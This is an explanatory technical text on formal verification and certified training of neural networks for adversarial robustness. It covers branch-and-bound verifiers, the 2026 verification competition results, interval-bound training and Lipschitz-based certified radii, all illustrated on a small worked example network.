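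A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does a counterexample exist?" belongs to NP because a computer can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The SAT encoding shows that the question is also at least as hard as every other question in NP, so it is NP-complete. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) credits the first proof of this result to Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017.

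NP-completeness means that every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks, unless P = NP, which would make every problem in NP efficiently solvable. If a network is not robust, a counterexample is a short proof of that. If it is robust, a proof has to rule out every counterexample, and some robust networks have no proof of polynomial length unless NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt both equalities. A better relaxation can shorten many proofs, but it can't remove this limit on proof length.

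### A ReLU as a binary choice

The on/off variable s that GCP-CROWN uses in its cuts gives an exact description of an unstable neuron with input z between l and u:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, h ≤ z − l(1 − s), s equal to 0 or 1.

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and h ≥ 0 then gives z ≥ 0. If s = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. All the other constraints of the network are linear, so verification becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can be applied to it.

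Now let s take any value from 0 to 1. For a given z, the limit us rises with s, and the limit z − l(1 − s) falls with s because l is negative. The largest possible h is where the two meet, at s = (z − l)/(u − l), and its value there is

h = u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper line of the triangle, so the relaxed program is the triangle linear program of the earlier sections.

Some formulations, including the one Xu and colleagues give, replace both limits with a single constant, M = the larger of |l| and |u|. The encoding is still exact when s must be 0 or 1, but letting s vary between 0 and 1 gives the triangle for the wider interval [−M, M]. For z between −1 and 3, that triangle allows h up to 1.5 at z = 0, while separate limits allow only up to 0.75. The looser relaxation leaves the solver with more splitting to do.

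Some unstable neurons need no binary variable. In the example network's margin, h₃ has a positive coefficient, so minimising the margin pushes h₃ down to its two lower inequalities, which already give its exact value. Only h₁ and h₂ need binary variables. Xu and colleagues develop this into a theory for the last hidden layer. When a verifier computes both a lower and an upper bound on an output, each unstable neuron in that layer needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems. With 20 unstable neurons, ten with positive coefficients and ten with negative ones, each problem has at most 1,024 cases instead of about a million.

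They also prove that the saving does not extend to earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, gets around this by treating each layer in turn as the last one and passing the tighter pre-activation bounds forward. Its largest improvements over β-CROWN on any benchmark were a 40% reduction in the timeout rate and a 66.7% reduction in running time.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers search by branch and bound, and so do most specialised verifiers. The procedure is as follows.

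1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, run the real network at the point where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the real margin there is zero or negative, the point is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Split the set in two, either by the sign of one unstable neuron's input or by cutting the range of one network input.
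4. Bound the margin on each piece. Prune the piece, meaning drop it from the search, if its bound is positive or if its constraints contradict each other, so that it contains no input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining pieces until none is left.

The pieces together cover the perturbation set, so the proof is sound if the bound on each piece is valid. Once every unstable neuron in a piece has a fixed state, the network is linear there and the linear program gives the exact minimum. The search therefore ends after finitely many steps, but 50 unstable neurons allow up to about 10¹⁵ pieces, so it is practical only if the verifier can prune most of them early. If the verifier runs out of time, the lowest bound among the pieces it has not split further is still a valid lower bound on M.

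NeuralSAT, which builds on logical solvers, adds learned rules to this search. When it finds that a combination of neuron states cannot lead to a counterexample, it records a rule that excludes the combination from the rest of the search. SAT solvers use the same technique, called conflict-driven clause learning.

### The example network in seven steps

On the square of radius 1, the triangle linear program has a minimum of −0.5 at the origin, but the real margin there is 1.5. The verifier therefore has no counterexample and has to split.

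Suppose it splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂, the input of the first neuron. Where the sign is negative, h₁ = 0, and only the second neuron still needs its upper line, ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1:

m ≥ 0.5 + h₃ − ½x₁ + ½x₂.

The lowest value on this piece is 0, at the point (0, −1), where the line allows h₂ = 1.5 instead of the true value, 1. Where the sign is positive, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and

m ≥ 0.5 + h₃ − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂,

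which falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). There the line allows h₂ = 1, but the true value is 0. Neither bound is positive, so the verifier splits both pieces again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

| Piece | First neuron | Second neuron | Linear program bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstable | unstable | −0.5 |
| 2 | off | unstable | 0 |
| 3 | on | unstable | −0.5 |
| 4 | off | off | 1.5 |
| 5 | off | on | 0.5 |
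| 6 | on | off | 0.5 |
| 7 | on | on | 0.5 |

Pieces 4 to 7 cover the square and all have positive bounds, so the input is certified after seven linear programs. The lowest of these bounds, 0.5, is also the true minimum. The third neuron is still unstable on pieces 5 and 6, but for the reason Xu and colleagues give, it doesn't need to be split.

### Split constraints as multipliers

A linear program for every piece is slow. The linear bounds of CROWN are much faster, but on their own they lose the constraint that defines the piece. Suppose the verifier splits the example network on its third neuron instead, and consider the piece where x₁ ≤ 0. Now h₃ = 0, and the upper lines for h₁ and h₂ give

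m ≥ −0.5 − x₁.

Since x₁ is at most 0 on this piece, the right-hand side is at least −0.5. But the dual norm formula minimises over the whole square, where x₁ reaches 1, and gives −1.5, which is lower than the bound before the split.

β-CROWN solves this by giving each split constraint a multiplier, as GCP-CROWN does for cuts. Because x₁ ≤ 0 on the piece, adding βx₁ can only lower the margin when β ≥ 0, so

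m ≥ m + βx₁ ≥ −0.5 − (1 − β)x₁.

The lowest value over the square is now −0.5 − |1 − β|, and β = 1 recovers the −0.5.

In a deeper network, the verifier does this during back-substitution. At a split neuron's layer, it adds β to the coefficient of that neuron's input z if the neuron is off, or subtracts β if it is on, and then continues towards the network's input. Each split adds one multiplier, which gradient ascent tunes together with the slopes α, as it does for cuts. By linear programming duality, the best multipliers and slopes give the same bound as the linear program for that piece, as long as both use the same pre-activation bounds.

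### Choosing what to split

Splitting on the third neuron does not improve the bound. On the other piece, where x₁ ≥ 0 and h₃ = x₁, the bound is also −0.5, so both pieces have the same bound as the original problem. The loss comes from the upper lines of h₁ and h₂, whose constants each lower the margin by 1, and not from the third neuron's relaxation.

Verifiers automate this diagnosis. A widely used score, BaBSR, uses the backward pass to estimate how much of the bound's slack comes from the constant term in each neuron's upper line. In the example, h₁ and h₂ tie for the highest score and h₃ scores zero. The scores can be wrong, and splitting an unhelpful neuron near the top of the search doubles the work below it.

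The verifier also has to choose which piece to work on next. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, criticise the usual practice of taking pieces in order of arrival. Their tool, Oliva, starts with the pieces that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how many splits produced each piece and how negative its bound is. In tests on 690 problems from five networks, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools for MNIST and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10.

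Oliva gains most on inputs that are not robust, because one counterexample ends the search. To certify a robust input, a verifier has to settle every piece, whatever the order. A second version of Oliva sometimes picks an unpromising piece at random, more often early in the search than later. With this randomness, repeated runs can find counterexamples that a fixed order reaches too late.

For networks with few inputs, splitting the inputs often works better than splitting neurons. Cutting the example's square at x₁ = 0 gives the same two pieces as the useless split on the third neuron, but the verifier now treats each piece as a smaller box and recomputes the ranges of the neurons' inputs on it.

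| Range of x₁ (x₂ from −1 to 1) | Range of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | Margin bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | [−2, 2] | −0.5 |
| −1 to 0 | [−2, 1] | 0.167 |
| 0 to 1 | [−1, 2] | −0.167 |
| 0 to 0.5 | [−1, 1.5] | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | [−0.5, 2] | 0.1 |

Five boxes are enough to certify the input. The three final bounds are not exact, but certification only requires them to be positive. Splitting the input box becomes impractical in high dimensions, since cutting every side once gives 32 pieces for five input dimensions and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image. Verifiers usually split neurons for image classifiers and inputs for small controllers.

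### Clipping the pieces

The two splits at x₁ = 0 differ only in the neurons' ranges. Verifiers that split neurons usually compute the pre-activation bounds once at the start and reuse them for every piece, because updating thousands of neurons on millions of pieces takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens these ranges during the search with less computation. The first pass already gives every neuron linear bounds in terms of the network's input, and each split gives a linear constraint on that input. The method combines the bounds and constraints in one of two ways.

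Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains the points allowed by a constraint, then recomputes all the neurons' input ranges from the stored linear bounds. In the example, the constraint x₁ ≤ 0 cuts the square to its left half. The first two neurons' input ranges shrink from [−2, 2] to [−2, 1], and the bound on that piece rises from −0.5 to 0.167. For a network with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing the ranges this way took 0.3 seconds per piece, while a full new pass could take 10 seconds.

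Complete clipping uses the constraint itself instead of a box. To find the lowest value of a·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it maximises

(a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ εⱼ|aⱼ + βgⱼ| + c + βh over β ≥ 0.

This is the dual norm formula with a multiplier β for the constraint. The expression is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where some aⱼ + βgⱼ equals zero. Sorting those points and finding where the slope changes sign gives the exact optimum without gradient steps.

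When there are several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the piece of the example where the first two neurons are off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Neither constraint alone limits x₁, but multipliers of ½ on both give x₁ ≤ 0, so the third neuron must be off too. In one comparison, a round of the method took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. A commercial linear programming solver, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate.

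When the verifier splits inputs, a bound that fails on the whole box can still verify part of it. On the right half of the square, the calculation gives m ≥ 0.167 − x₁/3, which is positive for x₁ below 0.5. The verifier can therefore clip the box to the strip from 0.5 to 1, where a new calculation gives a bound of 0.1, and skip a separate calculation for the box from 0 to 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping inside α,β-CROWN on three benchmarks with input splitting: stability proofs for a drone controller, the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and networks that predict quantities for computer systems. Times are totals over the instances verified.

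| Benchmark | Pieces, no clipping | Pieces, complete clipping | Seconds, no clipping | Seconds, relaxed clipping | Seconds, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | 115 | 99 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 3,124,100 relaxed; 1,533,068 complete | 281 | 151 | 169 |
| Computer systems | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | 1,581 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the pieces on the first benchmark but cut the running time by only 27%, and on the third it nearly doubled it. Its advantage is clearer on harder problems. For a larger drone stability proof, neither plain α,β-CROWN nor relaxed clipping finished within three days, but complete clipping finished in about 29 hours.

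On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, the gains are smaller but consistent. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, β-CROWN proved 119 of the CIFAR-100 benchmark's instances, of which at most 168 were provable. Clipping raised the number proved to 126, and clipping combined with cutting planes raised it to 131.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly contest, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and the time limits for a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, each chosen by at least half the participants, and the extended track had six more.

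| Tool | Regular score, of 2,400 | Extended score, of 600 | Properties proved, regular track | Counterexamples found, regular track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 600.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 574.0 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 478.0 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | no score | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | no score | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when its main new feature was Clip-and-Verify, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it lost most of its missing points on one benchmark of small vision transformers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances there, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most images that an attack could get the network to mislabel, and they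 warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's lead there is weak evidence that its method is better.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is the newest of the leading tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak is one of the contest's organisers. Vibecheck combines published techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN's optimised slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new". It finished 65.4 points behind a verifier that several research groups have developed for years, and the organisers listed no incorrect results for it.

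SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties, partly because it took part in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24. On the 16 regular benchmarks where the results list SuperSimple, it proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,607.

Even this comparison overstates what splitting adds on typical inputs. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could certify, and the baseline proved nothing on either. On a malware benchmark without such a filter, the baseline proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer programming, so its lead does not come from splitting alone.

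### Network sizes within reach

The results on individual benchmarks show that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
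| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers solved every instance for the largest network, the photograph classifier VGG-16, but left 77 instances open at a radius of 1/255 for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Some of the VGG-16 instances change only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and their designers had already discarded the images that simple bounds could certify. In 2017, some ACAS Xu properties took days or did not finish at all. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

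The number of unstable neurons matters more than the number of parameters, and it depends on how the network represents its function. A neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. The contest benchmark ReluSplitter rewrites networks in this way, making stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of its instances, which include the unmodified originals, while PyRAT solved 94 and the baseline 52.

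Memory is another limit. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* cuts a large network into parts and verifies them one at a time. The proof for each part assumes bounds on its inputs, which the proof for the previous part establishes, and the method refines these bounds when they are too loose. On 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many properties as leading verifiers did.

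Training also affects which networks a verifier can handle. The networks in the CIFAR-100 benchmark were trained using CROWN's bounds, so results on them are weak evidence about networks of the same size trained only for accuracy.

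## Training a network that is easy to certify

The verifiers in the previous sections analyze a network that has already been trained. Certified training includes a bound on the margin in the training loss, so that training produces weights for which the bounds are tight.

### Robust networks that verifiers cannot certify

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version of it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used it to train CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network used in most work on certified training. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 72.41% of test images correctly under strong attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. But the verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten images. Ten is a small sample, and the verifier would certify none of the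 ten about one time in ten even if the network's certified accuracy were 20%. But the result was the same for all five adversarially trained networks they checked, on three datasets. When they trained a CNN-7 with interval bounds in the loss, the network classified 68.39% of the images correctly under attack, and α,β-CROWN certified 65.08%.

An ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs at individual points, so two networks that compute the same function have the same loss, even if IBP is exact on one and useless on the other. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage unstable neurons or large weights whose effects cancel.

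The example network shows how including a bound in the loss changes this. Let w be the weight of x₂ in the first two neurons and a the weight of those neurons in the margin. Both are 1 in the original network.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − wx₂), m = 1.5 + h₃ − a(h₁ + h₂)

On the square of radius 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1 + w], so the IBP bound is 1.5 − 2a(1 + w), which is −2.5 for the original weights. Lowering either weight raises the bound. But the real margin at (1, 0), one of the points where it is lowest, does not depend on w, so adversarial training on that point would not change w. With w = ¼ and a = ½, the bound is 0.25, so IBP certifies the square.

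With the smaller w, h₁ and h₂ cancel less, so IBP overestimates the output range by less. The bound also improves when a neuron's whole input range falls below zero, because the neuron is then always off and passes on the interval [0, 0]. Training on intervals therefore tends to stabilize unstable neurons by switching them off.

These changes also alter the network's decisions. The original network picks B at (2, 0), with a margin of −0.5, while the new one picks A with a margin of 1.5. On the line x₁ = 0, the original picks B wherever |x₂| exceeds 1.5, but the new one does so only where |x₂| exceeds 12. If the training data contain examples of B between those values, the new network misclassifies them.

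### The robust loss and the training schedule

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, can be written in terms of the margins mᵢ against each rival class i:

loss = log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

The robust loss of an input is the largest value of this expression over the perturbation set, and robust training adjusts the weights to minimise the average robust loss over the training data. Computing the robust loss exactly is as hard as verification, but an attack gives a lower bound on it. Replacing each mᵢ with a certified lower bound gives an upper bound, called the verified loss, because the loss falls whenever a margin rises.

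The original example network has a lowest margin of 0.5 on the square, so its robust loss is 0.474. An attack that stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 1, gives a loss of 0.313, and the IBP lower bound of −2.5 on the margin gives 2.579.

Training usually runs in stages:

1. Warm-up: the network trains on the ordinary loss for a few epochs (passes through the training data).
2. Ramp-up: ε grows from 0 to its final value, exponentially for the first quarter of this stage and then linearly. The loss is κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (verified loss), and κ falls from 1 towards 0.
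3. Training continues at the full ε.

The slow start is necessary because interval widths compound from layer to layer, so an untrained network would have a very large verified loss at the full radius. The original IBP method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. Later work shortened this stage by starting from smaller random weights, which keep the intervals from growing too wide. It also added batch normalisation, a rescaling step, before each ReLU to correct the imbalance between neurons that are on and neurons that are off.

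Recent work had dropped the gradual change in κ and used at most one warm-up epoch. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched over all these settings together, with 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. They found that changing κ gradually was important for IBP and CROWN-IBP, and that training at a larger ε than the one to be certified often helped.

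### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* and found that training with the loosest gave the highest certified accuracy, even though a tighter relaxation certifies more images on a fixed network. The tightness score in the table is the area under the curve that plots the share of images certified against radius, for one ordinarily trained MNIST network. The two right-hand columns give certified accuracy after training with each relaxation, at ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

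| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

hBox substitutes back through linear layers and stable neurons, but replaces each unstable neuron with an interval. Across six combinations of dataset and network, a tighter relaxation beat IBP only once, when CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% against 40.4%.

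The cause must lie in the optimisation. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it would certify at least as many images on the weights that IBP training found. Training with hBox did not find weights that good.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the loss. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the bound. CROWN's bound is not continuous because its rule for the lower slope switches between 0 and 1. Suppose the example network's third neuron computes h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + b). For b just below 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and the margin bound on the square is −1.5. At b = 0 it uses slope 1 and the bound jumps to −0.5. Below the jump the bound does not vary with b, so its gradient with respect to b is zero and does not reflect the increase of 1 at b = 0.

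hBox has a similar jump at the point where a neuron becomes stable and its interval gives way to the exact relation h = z. IBP and DeepZ are continuous. DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l), approaches 1 as l rises to 0, and approaches 0 as u falls to 0, so it matches the stable cases at both ends.

The other property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights move. If all first-layer weights shift by a distance δ along the gradient, every IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ. Under DeepZ, each slope is a ratio of functions of δ, and every layer multiplies and adds such ratios. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 18 million in the worst case for a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, though the actual curve may be much simpler. Such functions can have many local optima. In one example from Jovanović and colleagues, gradient descent on DeepZ's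 bound gets stuck at a lower value than it reaches on IBP's.

Their cleanest test of continuity widened every IBP interval before each ReLU and changed nothing else of importance. One version always added 1 at each end. The others added an amount between 0 and 1 that jumped as the bounds moved, so their intervals were tighter. On MNIST, the constant version reached 80.0% certified accuracy, the version with few jumps 81.8%, and the version with a thousand times as many jumps 57.0%. With a maximum widening of 2, the same three versions reached 73.4%, 78.3% and 11.3%, and the last is about what a network scores by giving every digit the same label. The benefit of tighter intervals therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps greatly reduced accuracy.

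Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jump between slopes but creates another at u = 0, and removing that second jump makes the relaxation much looser. Both versions trained worse than CROWN, and none of the changes to tight relaxations that Jovanović and colleagues tried beat IBP. Their explanation fits the results, but five relaxations and two yes-or-no properties are too few to show how much each property contributes.

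IBP also benefits because training on intervals makes the intervals tighter, as the earlier comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks showed. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that training on other relaxations does not have this effect.

### Later use of tighter bounds

A partial way around the paradox is to start training with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and back-substitution for the final margin, and then shift weight towards plain IBP. With retuned settings, Kaulen and colleagues reached 60.94% certified accuracy and 76.33% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 this way, against 55.99% and 69.18% for IBP. Keeping more weight on the tighter bound until the end of training worked better at this radius. At 8/255, the best weight was close to zero, and IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy, at 35.35% against 34.41%. The advantage of loose intervals therefore depends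 on the radius. Mao and colleagues propose going further and training for multi-neuron relaxations, though those bounds take much more computation.

### Mixing an attack with an interval bound

Minimising the verified loss from IBP restricts the weights more than robustness requires, because that loss is far above the robust loss. The attack's loss is below the robust loss, and minimising it leaves the network uncertifiable. Since 2023 the leading methods for ReLU networks have minimised a loss between these two.

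SABR runs an attack, draws a box of radius τε around the point it finds, with τ below 1, and computes the IBP loss on that box alone. Where necessary, it moves the box's centre inwards to keep the box inside the perturbation set. In the example, if the attack reaches (1, 1) and τ = 0.2, both inputs range from 0.6 to 1 in the box. The IBP margin bound on this box is −0.3, compared with −2.5 on the whole square.

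MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

L = α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv, with α between 0 and 1,

where L_ver is the verified loss from IBP and L_adv is the loss at the attacked point. (This α is unrelated to the slope in α-CROWN.) For the example network and the attack that stopped at (0.5, 0.5), α = 0.071 would give exactly the robust loss of 0.474. In practice nobody knows the right value, so researchers tune it.

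Neither loss is an upper bound on the robust loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. Certification is still sound because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

Melis and colleagues tested a closely related loss, AD-CERT, which replaces L_adv with a penalty on the difference between two predictions: that of the network being trained on the attacked image, and that of an adversarially trained "teacher" network on the original. They lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

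### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

The 2026 verification contest included six networks trained with MTL-IBP, with a CNN-7 and a wider version for each of three settings. Four are the CIFAR-10 networks from the table in the first section, where the CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the CNN-7 has 27.81% certified and 41.21% standard accuracy, and the wider network has 28.35% and 41.89%.

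Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks across the six networks. Few checks timed out at radius 8/255, so a better verifier could improve results only slightly there, and progress at that radius has to come from training.

For the contest, the organisers drew ten checks per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 checks, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33 and NeuralSAT 20. The baseline that never splits found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

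### Accuracy given up, and recent progress

The adversarially trained CNN-7 networks of Melis and colleagues had standard accuracies of 88.67% at 2/255 and 73.55% at 8/255, about 5 and 16 points higher than the contest networks. At 2/255 the contest network may have lost only standard accuracy, since its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%, about what the adversarially trained network scored under attack. At 8/255 the contest network's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 36.83%, while the adversarially trained network scored 41.99% under attack.

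Larger models trained without certification are far more accurate under attack. Brau and colleagues report that the best such accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. Part of that lead comes from the extra data and computation rather than from training without certification.

The table shows CNN-7 results since 2021. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. For the retuned rows, Kaulen and colleagues list two settings, and the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy.

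| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2021 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| IBP, retuned 2026 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| SABR, retuned 2026 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned 2026 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
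| MTL-IBP, contest network | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

Since 2021, certified accuracy has risen by 13 points at 2/255 but by less than one point at 8/255, where standard accuracy improved by about eight. Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining with a different random seed could shift results by up to half a point, so AD-CERT's lead of 0.35 points over the contest network at 8/255 is too small to count as a real difference.

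Many published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse at 2/255, and nearly all settings did worse at 8/255.

Only a different kind of network has achieved higher certified accuracy at 8/255. SortNet, whose layers cannot amplify a change in their input, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves this radius out of its comparison of ReLU networks because methods based on Lipschitz constants have long performed better there.

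## Measuring the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

The limit on how much SortNet can amplify a change in its input is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Every network built from linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, even if its designers didn't plan for it. With an upper bound on this constant, certifying an input takes one run of the network and one division. It is hard to find an upper bound that isn't many times larger than the constant itself.

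### The constant as the largest gradient

Choose a norm for the inputs and a norm for the outputs. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

A global Lipschitz constant holds for all pairs of inputs, while a local one holds only for pairs inside a chosen region. A margin is a single number, so the output norm is just the absolute value, and only the input norm needs to be chosen.

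For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant of the margin is the largest dual norm of its gradient over all the linear pieces. The straight line from x to y crosses finitely many pieces. On a piece with gradient g, a step s changes the margin by g·s, which is at most ‖g‖*‖s‖ by Hölder's inequality. The steps all point the same way, so their lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, and the total change is at most the largest dual norm times ‖x − y‖. This bound is attained, because a short step inside a piece, in the direction that attains the dual norm, changes the margin by exactly ‖g‖* per unit of length.

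The example network has six pieces.

| Neurons on | Where | Gradient of the margin | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | x₁ above both x₂ and −x₂ | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| First and third | 0 < x₁ < x₂ | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second and third | 0 < x₁ < −x₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| First only | −x₂ < x₁ < 0 | (−1, −1) | √2 | 2 |
| Second only | x₂ < x₁ < 0 | (−1, 1) | √2 | 2 |
| None | x₁ below both x₂ and −x₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

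The margin's constant is therefore √2 for ℓ2 changes and 2 for ℓ∞ changes, whose dual norm is ℓ1.

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that a local version of this rule needs a convex region, because the line from x to y has to stay inside it. On a U-shaped region, for example, a function can climb slowly from one tip to the other. Its gradient is then small everywhere, but its values at the two tips, which lie close together, differ a lot.

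Each gradient must also belong to an actual piece of the network. At the origin, all three neurons of the example network are at their kinks, so software that applies the chain rule there has to pick a slope for each one. Picking 1 for the first two and 0 for the third gives (−2, 0), which has norm 2 but is not the gradient of any piece.

### From a constant to a certified radius

If L is at least the margin's Lipschitz constant, a change δ lowers the margin by at most L‖δ‖. The margin m(x) therefore stays positive as long as

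‖δ‖ < m(x)/L.

With several rival classes, each margin has its own constant, and the certified radius is the smallest of the ratios.

Often only a constant for the whole vector of scores is available, measured in ℓp for both inputs and scores. The margin is the product a·F of the score vector F with a vector a that has a 1 for the predicted class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, a change in F moves the margin by at most ‖a‖_q times its ℓp length, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and ‖a‖_q = 2^(1/q). This gives the certificate that Brau and colleagues make the central theorem of their tutorial:

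radius = m(x) / (2^(1/q) L).

The extra factor is √2 for ℓ2, 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1.

Using one Lipschitz constant for all classes takes less computation, but it does not account for scores that move together. Where all three neurons of the example network are on, score A rises at rate 1 and score B at rate 2 as x₁ grows. The score vector therefore changes at rate √5, which is its ℓ2 constant, and the certified radius at the origin is 1.5/(√2·√5), or about 0.47. The margin's own constant, √2, gives a radius of 1.5/√2, or about 1.06.

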